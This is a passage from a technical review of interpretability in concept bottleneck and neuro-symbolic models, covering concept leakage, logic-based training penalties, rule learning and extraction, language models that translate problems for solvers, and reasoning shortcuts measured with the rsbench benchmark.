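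Both conditions concern interventions, so testing them requires finding or making pictures in which only one property changes. A test set in which red birds usually have red wings is not enough. Identifiability theorems come close to guaranteeing alignment when they show that each latent variable can be recovered up to a continuous invertible function, because such a function of one variable always rises or always falls. But the user must also have a name for that variable. For example, the processes that ripen an apple cause its appearance, yet most people only have a concept of its redness. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient, so the same model can be interpretable to one user and not to another.

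The simplest version of the definition assumes that each property can change without affecting the others. Marconato and colleagues extend it to groups of properties and to properties that influence one another. But alignment concerns only the step from the image to the concepts, so a model with perfectly aligned concepts may still base its answer on very few of them.

### Concepts without human labels

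Most datasets have no concept labels, and paying experts to add them is expensive. Newer methods get labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. In a typical method, a language model generates concepts that might help distinguish the classes. CLIP, a vision-language model, then turns the image and each concept's description into vectors, and the similarity between them serves as the concept's value. Another method uses an object detector to check whether each concept is present and where, which helps filter out mistakes.

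Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested three methods that label concepts automatically, using three datasets with human labels. The automatic labels sometimes differed considerably from the human ones, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Models could also give the right answers while using poor concepts, and task accuracy was not strongly correlated with concept quality. A developer who checks only the final answers could therefore miss bad concepts.

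Part of their test was a leakage score that works for the whole bottleneck. They rank the *k* concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, going by the true labels. For each ℓ, they train one simple classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the predicted values, and record how much better the second one does (gap_ℓ). The score is

LEAK = (1/*kZ*) · Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

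where *Z* scales the maximum to 1. The reasoning is that concepts with little bearing on the answer shouldn't predict it well, so if their predicted values do, they probably contain information from elsewhere.

The researchers gave every method the human-made list of concepts, so they tested only the automatic labelling. In practice, the list often comes from a language model and may include concepts that are irrelevant or can't be seen in a picture. The full process could therefore do worse than these tests suggest.

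A more radical approach removes the list of concepts. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) have a model describe each image in ordinary sentences and train a classifier on the text alone. Because visual features cannot bypass the caption, they call the method "leakage-free" by construction. But a caption can still contain more than a list of attributes. If it named the species, for instance, the classifier could copy the name, and the explanation would not help anyone understand how the system recognised the bird.

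### A causal graph over the concepts

In a standard bottleneck, every concept feeds directly into the answer and none affects another, so when a user corrects one value, the rest stay the same even if they should change too. For example, male cardinals are red and females are mostly brown. If a model mistakes a female for a male, correcting "male" should also make it less confident about "red plumage".

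Concept graph models, which De Felice and colleagues and Dominici and colleagues developed in 2025, allow some concepts to be causes of others. In the example, the model might compute red plumage from both the image and the bird's sex:

*red* = *f*₁(*male*, *x*)  *answer* = *f*₂(*red*, *crest*)

Changing *male* now changes *red* and then the answer, while changing *red* affects only the answer, because the arrow runs from *male* to *red*. The concepts therefore form a structural causal model, and an explanation can follow a chain of steps instead of only listing contributions.

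The graph describes how the model computes, which may differ from how the world works. If the arrow between two concepts points the wrong way, correcting one will introduce an error into the other. Choosing the direction from data raises the difficulties described earlier for latent variables, although named variables make it easier to consult an expert. A graph also doesn't stop *male* from leaking information about the background, since *male* is still a predicted number.

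### Training concepts to matter

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents CCW-Net, which adds a concept layer to a trained network. It represents each concept as a vector whose length, between 0 and 1, shows how strongly the concept is present. An attention layer computes the answer from these vectors, and a concept whose vector is zero adds nothing to the sum.

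Training penalises violations of three causal conditions. Here, *h*(*M*) is the output given all the concept vectors *M*, *h*(0) is the output with every concept switched off, and *d*ⱼ is the change in output when only concept *j* is switched on.

- Necessity: if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that represents its presence should not change *h*(*M*).
- Sufficiency: *h*(0) plus the *d*ⱼ of the concepts that are present should equal the right answer.
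- Independence: the *d*ⱼ of all the concepts should add up to *h*(*M*) − *h*(0).

An optional fourth penalty keeps a few concepts from accounting for the whole effect. The necessity condition, taken literally, conflicts with test-time correction. If a model overlooks a crest, a user must be able to switch that concept on and change the answer, but the condition trains the model to ignore such corrections. Because it is only one of several penalties, it discourages the model from responding to a correction but doesn't rule it out.

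Rountree and colleagues measured what share of the total effect on the output came from concepts labelled as present:

| Task | CCW-Net with causal training | CCW-Net without it | Earlier concept model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling a simulated aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving a simulated racing car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying birds (CUB) | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

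The architecture accounts for most of the improvement. The causal penalties made a much bigger difference when the researchers added a placebo concept to the aircraft task, where they cut the placebo's share of the effect from 98.2% to 28.2%. Accuracy on the real concepts was about the same with and without the penalties, so it would not have revealed the model's reliance on the placebo. On the racing task, CCW-Net's driving commands had a squared error of 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier model, although both appeared to complete the course.

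The most striking result is for birds, where concepts labelled as absent accounted for 58.4% of the effect in the standard bottleneck. The researchers measured this by setting each of the 112 concepts to "absent" in turn, recording how far the output moved, and dividing by the total movement for that photograph. Only about 7 concepts are present in a typical photograph, so the absent ones would have accounted for 94% if the effect had been spread evenly. On average, a present concept had roughly eleven times the effect of an absent one. The bottleneck was using its concepts, but the small effects of the many absent ones added up.

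The measure detects values above 0 for attributes that are supposed to be absent. It does not penalise a model for using a missing crest as evidence, because setting a value of 0 to 0 changes nothing. Some of the values it detects are fractions of the kind that leak information, and others are mistakes. The bottleneck's concept accuracy of 97.7% means about 2.6 mistakes per photograph, which is a lot when only 7 attributes are present. CCW-Net's accuracy was 99.6%, or about 0.4 mistakes per photograph, so part of its advantage may come from better concept predictions.

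Rountree and colleagues say that this comparison isolates the effect of the architecture, since neither model had the causal penalties. But the models' training also differed, with concept errors given a weight of 1 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the bottleneck. The underlying image network had also been trained on about 80% of the test photographs, and the paper doesn't report how often either model named the right species. The 58.4% comes from a single preprint, so it is best read as a reason to run the test on other bottlenecks, not as a general estimate of how much they misuse their concepts.

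### Compared with an ordinary network

On CUB, an ordinary network of the same type was more accurate than all three bottlenecks. Its error fell from 17.5% to 16.2% when Koh and colleagues also trained it to predict the concept labels, without making its answer depend on them. The labels were therefore useful, and the bottlenecks lost accuracy because their answers had to be based on the concepts alone.

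Labelling 112 attributes in every CUB photograph would take about 1.3 million judgements. Labelling each species once takes only 22,400, but species-level labels can't record that a particular bird is a brown female or has its wings hidden. Concept labels can reduce the number of examples a model needs. On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck matched the ordinary network with a quarter of the data, but there was no such reduction on CUB.

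A bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends only on the listed values, provided the input has no other route to the answer. An ordinary network does not guarantee this, and linear probes recovered the bird attributes from it with almost three times as many errors as the bottleneck made. If the concept list is nearly complete, independent training with rounded values seems the best choice for someone who needs to trust the explanations, because a person can see and correct the remaining errors. If the list is incomplete, that choice may lose too much accuracy, and a joint model may recover the lost accuracy through leakage.

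## How does a neuro-symbolic model produce an explanation?

A concept bottleneck usually adds up its concept values with learned weights, so its explanation is a list of contributions. Many neuro-symbolic models replace that sum with explicit rules or a program, and a reader can then follow a decision step by step. How much of the decision the steps cover depends on where the rules act. Stan sorts methods by whether symbols enter during training, in the running model or only afterwards, and the main designs differ accordingly in what they offer a reader:

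| Design | Where the rules act | What a reader can see | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network feeding a logic program | In every decision | A proof leading from named facts to the answer | Why the network recognised those facts |
| Logic as a training penalty | In training only | Whether an answer obeys the rules | How the network reached it |
| Learned rules | In every decision | The rules themselves | Where the input facts came from |
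| Rules extracted from a network | In an imitation of the network | Short rules that usually give the same answers | The network's own computation |
| Language model with a solver | In the solving step | A formal version of the problem and its solution | Why the language model wrote that version |

### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard teaching example comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which connects neural networks to a probabilistic logic programming language. The system takes two images, each of a handwritten digit, and outputs their sum. For each image, a neural network outputs a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. A one-line program written by a person then defines the total as *Z* if the first image shows *i*, the second shows *j*, and *i* + *j* = *Z*.

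Suppose the network outputs these probabilities, with 0 for all other digits:

| | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First image | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second image | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The probability of a total *s* is the sum over all pairs of digits that produce it:

*P*(total = *s*) = Σ_{i+j=s} *p*₁(*i*) · *p*₂(*j*)

Two pairs of digits add up to 8. The pair (3, 5) has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and (5, 3) has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the total is 8 with probability 0.54. The next most likely total is 6, with probability 0.24. The system therefore answers 8, and its explanation is the most probable proof: the first image shows a 3, the second shows a 5, and 3 + 5 = 8. That proof accounts for 89% of the probability of the answer.

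A user who sees that the second digit is a 3 can correct it, and the answer changes to 6 with probability 0.8. The explanation of the addition step is completely faithful, because the program the user sees is the one that computed the answer. However, the proof does not explain why the network classified the first image as a 3. Explaining that would require a heat map or an intervention on the network, and those methods have their own difficulties.

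Training requires only the correct total for each sum. If the total is 8, the loss is −log 0.54, and gradient descent changes the network to make 8 more probable. Raising *p*₁(3) by 0.01 adds 0.006 to the probability of 8, while raising *p*₁(5) by 0.01 adds 0.003, so training favours reading the first image as a 3. Over many sums, the network can learn to read unlabelled digits, although in some tasks it can learn the wrong meanings and still get the right totals.

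Adding the probabilities of proofs works here because the two images can't show both (3, 5) and (5, 3), but proofs often overlap. Suppose a clinic refers a patient if the lesion has an irregular border (probability 0.5) or an uneven colour (0.4, independently). Adding gives 0.9, which counts lesions with both features twice. The right answer is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. DeepProbLog therefore compiles the proofs into a circuit that counts each possible case once. A reader who sees only the most probable proof would think the border alone explained the referral, though the colour also supported it.

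Other systems of this kind replace the logic program with a different symbolic procedure. To answer "How many red cubes are there?", a visual question-answering system might select the cubes, keep the red ones and count them. This list of steps is the explanation. Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, describe a system by Ding and colleagues that identifies objects in a video and their properties, such as speed, then gives them to a physics simulator that predicts what happens next. In all of these systems, any errors in the objects and properties that the network supplies can carry over into the explanation.

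### Rules that act only during training

Running a logic program for every decision can be slow, and some developers only want a network to respect certain rules. They can add a penalty for breaking the rules to the training loss. Stan gives the general form as

*L*(θ) + λ · *L*_sym(θ; *C*)

where θ stands for the network's weights, *L* is the ordinary loss, *C* is the set of rules and *L*_sym measures how badly the network breaks them. A larger λ enforces the rules more strictly but can reduce accuracy if they are wrong or incomplete.

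Semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats the network's outputs as independent probabilities and asks how likely it is that random yes-or-no answers drawn from them would satisfy the rule. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose a network must assign a bird to exactly one of three species, and outputs 0.9 for cardinal, 0.8 for tanager and 0.1 for phainopepla. Three combinations satisfy the rule:

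- only cardinal: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162
- only tanager: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072
- only phainopepla: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002

The total is 0.236, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.236 = 1.44. If the network output 1, 0 and 0, the loss would be 0. The calculation doesn't use the true species, so a developer can apply it to unlabelled photographs. Training with this loss pushes the network towards a single species but gives no information about which one is right.

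Logic Tensor Networks, which Badreddine and colleagues described in full in 2022, give statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Under one common set of definitions, "not *a*" is 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" is *ab*, and "if *a* then *b*" is 1 − *a* + *ab*. For example, if the network outputs 0.9 for cardinal and 0.6 for crest on a photograph, the rule "if a bird is a cardinal, it has a crest" has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.64. A formula for "every" then combines the rule's truth values for many birds into one value, and training raises that value.

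Training can raise this rule's truth value by making the network more confident that the bird has a crest or less confident that it is a cardinal. If the cardinal output falls to 0, the rule counts as fully true because it no longer applies. Only labelled cardinals or other rules prevent this solution. A high satisfaction score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the relationship a rule describes.

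Once training ends, the developer discards the penalty and keeps the weights. The network then identifies a cardinal as any other network does, and no record shows whether the crest rule affected that decision. Stan notes that when symbols shape only the training, explanations "are not guaranteed at inference". A user can still check that an answer obeys the rule, but a network could pass that check by identifying cardinals by their red feathers and crests by their outline, without connecting the two.

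A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rules on new inputs, but building the rules into the architecture can. For example, if a network scores the three species and its final step selects exactly one, it can't output two. It isn't always clear which category a method belongs to. Stan's comparison of architectures places logic-tensor layers among the methods that inject knowledge in training, but the review's list of hybrid models also includes the 2022 work on Logic Tensor Networks. In practice, it matters more whether the deployed system still evaluates the rules. If a developer keeps the logical formulas and runs them on the network's outputs, a reader can see the truth value of each one.

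### Rules learned from examples

Someone has to write the rules for all of these systems. Inductive logic programming tries to learn them instead, from known facts and from examples of what should and shouldn't follow. Evans and Grefenstette made this search compatible with gradient descent in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2018). Their method, ∂ILP, works roughly as follows:

1. Generate candidate rules from a template that limits their form.
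2. Give each candidate an adjustable weight.
3. Apply the weighted rules to the known facts for a fixed number of steps, which gives every possible conclusion a degree of truth.
4. Compare those degrees with the examples, adjust the weights and repeat.
5. Read off the rules with the highest weights.

Suppose Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's. In the training examples, Ann is Cal's grandparent but not Bob's. One candidate rule makes *X* the grandparent of *Y* if *X* is the parent of a parent of *Y*, while the other only requires *X* to be the parent of *Y*. In a simplified version, the rules have weights *w* and 1 − *w*, so the model assigns confidence *w* to Ann being Cal's grandparent and 1 − *w* to her being Bob's. The loss on the two examples is −2 log *w*, which is lowest when *w* = 1, so training selects the right rule.

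The rule can be an unusually good explanation because it applies to families outside the training data and a person can check it directly. But it describes the model accurately only if the weights have settled near 0 or 1. If training had stopped at *w* = 0.7, the model would still assign a value of 0.3 to the claim that Ann is Bob's grandparent, and printing only the first rule would hide this.

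∂ILP's main difficulty is the number of candidate rules. With 20 relations, there are 20³ = 8,000 ways to chain three of them together and 3.2 million ways to chain five. Later methods try to search fewer of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of work on language and vision, describes DFORL, which Gao and colleagues published in 2024. DFORL collects only facts within a few steps of the entities in question, turns them into vectors for a neural network, restricts the form of the rules and introduces the training material in stages. According to the survey, it looks promising for uses such as drug design, but its results are inconsistent on WN18RR, a test of filling in missing relations between words.

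The choice of rule language also affects how hard the rules are to extract. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* ranks the if-then rules of logic programming as the hardest to extract and finite automata, which describe permitted sequences of steps, as the easiest. Automata suit a machine that moves between a few states, but they can't easily express rules about relationships, such as who is whose grandparent.

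All of these methods start from facts that somebody has written down. To learn rules from photographs, a system needs a neural network to produce the facts, and the network's errors carry over into the system's explanations.

### Rules extracted from a trained network

A developer who already has a working network can leave it unchanged and fit rules to its behaviour. The simplest procedure runs the network on many inputs, records its answers and trains a short decision tree or rule list to reproduce them. The main measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree:

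fidelity = (1/*n*) · Σ **1**[ rules(*xᵢ*) = network(*xᵢ*) ]

Fidelity measures how closely the rules match the network's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. If the network mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma, faithful rules should make the same mistake. A rule list that is more accurate than the network may be a better classifier, but it describes the network less well because it doesn't reproduce all of the network's errors.

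High fidelity can mean very little when one answer is much more common than the other. If a skin classifier flags 100 of 1,000 photographs, the rule "never flag anything" has a fidelity of 90%. An average can also hide a group for which the rules fail. Suppose the rules always agree with the network for 95% of patients but only 60% of the time for the other 5%. Their overall fidelity is still 98%. Stan therefore recommends reporting fidelity separately for different groups, along with the rules' coverage (the share of cases they apply to), size and stability.

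Rules can agree with the model on every test case without being faithful to how it works, which was Rudin's objection to imitations. If rulers and irregular borders always appear together in the test photographs, the rules "flag rulers" and "flag irregular borders" will match the model equally often. The test should therefore include photographs edited to show only one of the two.

Some methods extract rules from a network's activations instead of only from its answers. NeSyFOLD, by Padalkar and colleagues, converts the strength of each filter's response in the last convolutional layer into a yes-or-no fact, then learns rules that connect those facts to the classes. The rules can then replace the network's final layers, so that they determine the output instead of imitating it, but someone still has to name the filters correctly.

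Developers can also train a network so that rules will fit it better. Michel–Delétie and Sarker describe a training method by Kasioumi and colleagues that makes fewer image filters respond at once, so that a rule-extraction algorithm can approximate the network's predictions. Without such training, the usual problem is the size of the rules. Stan reports that short rule lists and trees often match a network's predictions closely on tabular data, but on images they either become too large to read or cover only a small region of cases. Rules can also go out of date. If a hospital buys a new camera, for example, the network may respond to images in ways the old rules no longer match, even though the network itself hasn't changed.

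### Language models that write for a solver

Large language models offer a way to avoid writing rules by hand for each problem. The model translates a question from English into logic or code, and a separate program solves it. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the facts, rules and question in a formal language.
2. A solver suited to that language derives the answer. If the solver reports an error, the language model sees the message and revises its translation.
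3. The system converts the result back into one of the answer options.

On FOLIO, a set of logic problems that people wrote in English, GPT-4 answered about 71% correctly when it reasoned in words and 79% with the solver. On questions from the American law school admission test, the solver raised its score from 35% to 43%. On PrOntoQA, an easier artificial test, the solver lowered its score from about 99% to 83%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these scores are useful mainly for showing the method's weak point.

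Similar systems appeared in the same year. *LINC*, by Olausson and colleagues, has the language model translate each problem several times, runs a theorem prover on every translation and takes the most common answer. *SatLM*, by Ye and colleagues, has the model state the problem's conditions and leaves the solver to plan the solution. Earlier systems had the model write a program that computed the answer step by step.

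The solver's work is the most reliable part of these explanations. A theorem prover can output each step of its derivation, and a small independent program can confirm that every step follows. Language models' explanations in ordinary prose can't be checked this way. But a proof only shows that the conclusion follows from the formal statements, not that those statements mean the same as the original English.

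### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Take the rule "No patient goes home unless a doctor has signed the form." The right translation is that, for every patient *x*,

goes_home(*x*) → signed(*x*)

Suppose the language model reverses the arrow and writes signed(*x*) → goes_home(*x*). A doctor has signed Ana's form, and the question is whether she goes home. The correct translation isn't enough to answer it, because a signature is necessary but may not be sufficient. With the reversed rule, however, the solver proves that she goes home. The proof is valid, so a checker would accept it.

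Some translation errors are easy to detect because the solver can't run the result. For *Logic-LM* with GPT-4, about 80% of the first translations of FOLIO problems ran, compared with a third for the law school questions. Errors that the solver doesn't detect are more worrying. Among the translations that ran, about 20% led to wrong answers on FOLIO and about 40% on the law school questions. Most of these wrong answers probably came from the translation, since the solver rarely makes mistakes, although some of the tests' official answers may be wrong. The rate of bad translations could be higher than these figures, because a wrong translation sometimes gives the right answer by luck.

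Olausson and colleagues found that some translations contain syntax errors, while others leave out unstated facts, such as that a person in Paris is in France. Others lose information through a poor choice of symbols. If one sentence becomes "lives_in(Ana, Paris)" and another "resident_of_Paris(Ana)", the solver treats them as unrelated facts and may fail to find a proof. Translation errors therefore often lead to an unreliable "unknown", as well as a false "yes".

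Newer language models have not removed the problem. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) tested five frontier models. Translating questions for a solver changed accuracy by anywhere from +34.8% on logical tasks to −44.5% on factual ones. The loss on factual questions makes sense, because a solver can't supply knowledge missing from the translation. The models' token probabilities, a common measure of confidence, did not identify the bad translations. Measuring how much the structure of the formal output varied between attempts worked better on logical tasks.

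Mathematicians and programmers make these errors too. *ReForm* (2025), which studies the translation of mathematics into a language a proof checker can read, reports that even human experts' translations contained errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of cases. People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into formal language by hand before AlphaProof attempted them, so its success there is evidence of its ability to prove statements but not to translate them.

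One response is to translate each statement several times and have a solver check whether the versions are logically equivalent. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025) does this for statements about written policies, and people can help formalise the policy. It reports soundness above 99%, meaning that the system almost never declared a statement valid when it wasn't. That is a much stronger result than those for general logic problems, but the task is narrower, and somebody can inspect the formal policy once and reuse it many times. The translations can also agree and still be wrong if they share a mistake, such as reversing the same implication.

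A symbolic check may also test whether a claim fits a set of rules rather than whether it is true. *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* (Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi) describes a 2025 system by Boulakbech and Wannous in which a language model proposes new facts for a tourism database. A symbolic layer then checks them against an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of thing in a domain and how they can be related. Such a check can reject a claim that a hotel is located inside a restaurant menu, but not a false claim that a particular hotel has a swimming pool, since hotels can have pools.

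### How often do researchers measure the explanations?

Several reviews have counted papers in this field, and all found far more claims of interpretability than tests of it. None gives a reliable percentage for the whole field.

Michel-Delétie and Sarker searched eight leading conferences from 2021 and 2022 for neuro-symbolic papers on any aspect of trustworthiness, including privacy, fairness and safety. They found 54, and all but two were about interpretability. They cite only five with user studies. They report that researchers usually assess the interpretability of their own systems, and that papers do not often test whether an explanation matches the actual decision. They included only papers in which trustworthiness was a central motivation, so testing may be even rarer in papers that mention interpretability as a side benefit.

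They set aside 16 papers that learned rules and classified most of the others by the explanations each offered. Of 34 papers, 24 built the explanation into the model, eight added it afterwards, and two were unclear. This is encouraging because a built-in explanation is more likely to be faithful. But a built-in trace can still omit the part that matters, as the digit example shows, so counting designs can't replace measuring faithfulness.

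Stan covers a longer period, from January 2017 to June 2025, and 273 studies:

| When symbols enter | Studies | 2020–2022 | 2023 to June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training (extraction) | 79 | 37 | 35 |
| During training (injection) | 71 | 18 | 42 |
| In the running model (hybrid) | 123 | 46 | 69 |

Extraction has stopped growing, while the other two approaches have expanded. The review found few studies with human subjects, but did not count how many papers measured interpretability. Its totals also come from a sample, since an algorithm selected a varied set of 535 papers from 3,749 candidates, and 262 of these met the criteria. Experts added 11 more during peer review, partly because the search terms had missed important work on concept bottlenecks and logic layers.

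Loesch and colleagues reviewed 63 systems that reason over ontologies or knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". They catalogued 83 datasets and concluded that researchers do too little to evaluate logical correctness, robustness and explainability. They describe nine systems in which a neural network works inside or alongside a symbolic procedure. For eight of these, the only reported measures are of the quality or speed of the answers, typically the share of correct answers or how high the right answer ranks in a list. For the ninth, researchers also measured how often the outputs satisfy the ontology's constraints, which tests consistency but not whether anyone can understand the result.

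Systems are difficult to compare even on accuracy. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* analysed 172 papers and found that researchers often test a new method on toy tasks tailored to its features. Papers that used the same baseline model on the WN18RR dataset reported substantially different results for it. The survey also criticises papers that apply the neuro-symbolic label to methods they present as reasoning or interpretable but that contain no structured symbols. A claim of interpretability in a title or abstract is therefore poor evidence that a system even has rules a person could read.

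### Why these systems are hard to scale

The computation needed for exact inference grows quickly with the size of the problem. Two single digits have 100 possible combinations, but two four-digit numbers have 10⁸ and two 15-digit numbers have 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Addition requires far fewer checks if a program works from right to left and keeps only the carry. Each place then needs at most 200 cases (100 pairs of digits, with or without a carry), so 15 places need at most 3,000. Most problems lack this kind of structure, and computing the exact probability of a logical formula is intractable in general.

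Developers can instead approximate the result by keeping only the most probable proofs. In the earlier example, keeping one proof would lower the probability of 8 from 0.54 to 0.48, which makes little difference, but a decision that rests on thousands of unlikely proofs could change completely. Developers can also train a neural network to estimate the result. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken and colleagues, 2023) did this and handled sums of 15-digit numbers. But because the estimate comes from another network, readers again can't follow part of the reasoning.

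Experts have to agree on the rules, resolve conflicts and update the rules when knowledge changes, and faster computers don't reduce this work. Stan warns that a strict rule can suppress a valid pattern that the network found and the experts had missed. Simple rules take less work but can't express much. Michel–Delétie and Sarker note that many systems use propositional logic, which can state that a particular patient has a fever but can't state a general relation between patients and doctors. First-order logic can state such relations, but the number of possible formulas then grows very rapidly. Many systems also need training data with labels for the intermediate symbols, and large datasets of this kind are rare.

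Some tasks have no clean symbols. Stan's example is distinguishing casual conversation from hate speech, which depends on tone and context in ways nobody has reduced to a list of conditions. Degrees of truth help with vague terms such as "irregular border", but only if experts can agree on the terms. Successful systems usually keep to a small vocabulary chosen for one task. Language models extend these methods to many more problems because they can translate almost any text into symbols. But when a text's meaning depends on tone or intent, even a person has trouble judging whether the translation is right.

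## Do neuro-symbolic models learn the meanings that their rules assume?

DeepProbLog learns to read handwritten digits from only their sums, but a sum doesn't always determine which digits the images show. If a network reads a 3 as a 1 and a 2 as a 4, it still gets the right sum for 3 + 2, and its explanation is a valid proof that 1 + 4 = 5. Rounding the concept values mostly prevents leakage, but it doesn't prevent this kind of error, called a reasoning shortcut, because a shortcut can produce a confident 0 or 1 that represents the wrong concept.

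Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define the problem formally. Let *g* be the true concepts in an input, β the rules that turn concepts into an answer, and α the map from the true concepts to the ones the network reports. The map α is a reasoning shortcut if

α(*g*) ≠ *g* for at least one *g*, and β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data

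Such a map fits the training answers as well as the correct one does, so training has no reason to prefer the correct one, and more examples of the same combinations don't help. If each input shows one unambiguous set of concepts and each set has one right answer, then

number of shortcuts = Σ_α **1**[β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every training *g*] − 1

The sum runs over all the maps the network could learn, and subtracting 1 removes the correct one. The formula counts only maps that give each concept a definite value. A network could also spread its probability over several shortcuts, but in probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, a count of zero rules out these mixtures too.

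### Sixty ways to read two sums

Suppose the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, an example that Marconato and colleagues use, and the network reads each image separately. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, from (0, 9) to (9, 0), and six pairs add up to 5. The network can therefore assign values to the four digits in 10 × 6 = 60 ways that fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. Additional requirements reduce the number:

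| What training requires | Assignments that fit | Wrong ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two sums | 60 | 59 |
| The sums, with a different value for each digit | 36 | 35 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 | 14 |
| The sums and 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 | 5 |
| The sums and the products (20 and 6) | 4 | 3 |
| The sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the value of 5, and the other sums then fix 4, 3 and 2 in turn. The products still allow wrong assignments, although Marconato and colleagues write that they leave only the correct one. A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and exchanging 2 and 3 also leaves the sum and product unchanged.

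If the training data include every pair of digits, doubles such as 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2 fix the value of each digit, so a network that reads each digit separately has no shortcuts. A network that sees both digits at once can still report them in the wrong order. Doubles don't help with "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 both give 0. A network can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still get every answer right.

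Wang and colleagues proved a version of this result for finite training sets. Suppose a single network reads each of the *k* digits separately, and filling all *k* positions with the same digit gives a different answer for each digit. The network's concept error is then at most proportional to (answer error)^(1/*k*). For two digits, reducing the answer error a hundredfold lowers this bound only tenfold.

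For larger tasks, it is hard to tell whether any shortcuts exist. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that the question is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm answers it quickly for every task. A quick test, checking whether exchanging any two concept values would produce a wrong answer, can miss shortcuts. The paper gives a counterexample in which every such exchange produces a wrong answer, but a longer cycle (for example, 1 read as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1) could still leave the answers correct.

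### Pedestrians and red lights

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Three of the four combinations of these concepts require it to stop, and a network can report any of the three in place of any other. That gives 3³ = 27 maps that always lead to the right action, 26 of them wrong, even if the training set contains every combination. Two of these shortcuts have very different consequences if the developer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for people:

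| What the network reports | Ordinary driving | Emergency, pedestrian ahead | Emergency, red light only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The correct concepts | Always right | Stops | Proceeds |
| "Pedestrian" for either | Always right | Stops | Stops unnecessarily |
| "Red light" for either | Always right | Drives on | Proceeds |

The car's ordinary driving record would not distinguish these networks, but comparing its explanations with the scene would. When a pedestrian crosses, the network in the last row correctly stops the car but gives a red light as the reason. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would offer no protection if the proof relied on this network's definition of "pedestrian".

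Reasoning shortcuts do no harm if a developer needs only correct answers and never changes the rules. In some tasks, the concepts are interchangeable. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent has to collect both a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. The agent can confuse the two objects and still play perfectly, but the mistake could matter in a new game that requires only the gem.

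A network can also satisfy rules without using their concepts at all. For example, it can satisfy the rule that every cardinal has a crest by never reporting a cardinal. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, most serious when the rules provide most of the supervision. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights, by contrast, detects something relevant but gives it the wrong name.

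### Measuring shortcuts with rsbench

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, released rsbench to study these failures systematically. It has eight tasks in arithmetic, logic and driving. Four of them matter most here:

- MNIST-EvenOdd asks for the sum of two handwritten digits, but the training data contain only some pairs, in which both digits are even or both are odd.
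- Kand-Logic shows sets of coloured shapes and asks whether they follow a pattern, such as every image having the same number of shapes with the same colour.
- BDD-OIA uses real dashcam images, 16,082 of them for training. The system has to decide whether a car can go forward, stop, turn left or turn right, based on 21 concepts such as a green light or an obstacle.
- SDD-OIA is a synthetic version of BDD-OIA, with rendered scenes that let researchers control which concepts appear and change the traffic rules.

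Its main measure of concept quality is F1, which combines the share of a network's detections that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. The benchmark averages F1 over the concepts, and a perfect score is 1. A second measure, concept collapse, is 1 − *p*/*m*, where *m* is the number of true concept values and *p* is the number that the network uses. A network that reads ten digits using four values has a collapse of 0.6. But a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 has a collapse of 0, so low collapse doesn't show that the concepts are right. Both measures require concept labels, at least for testing.

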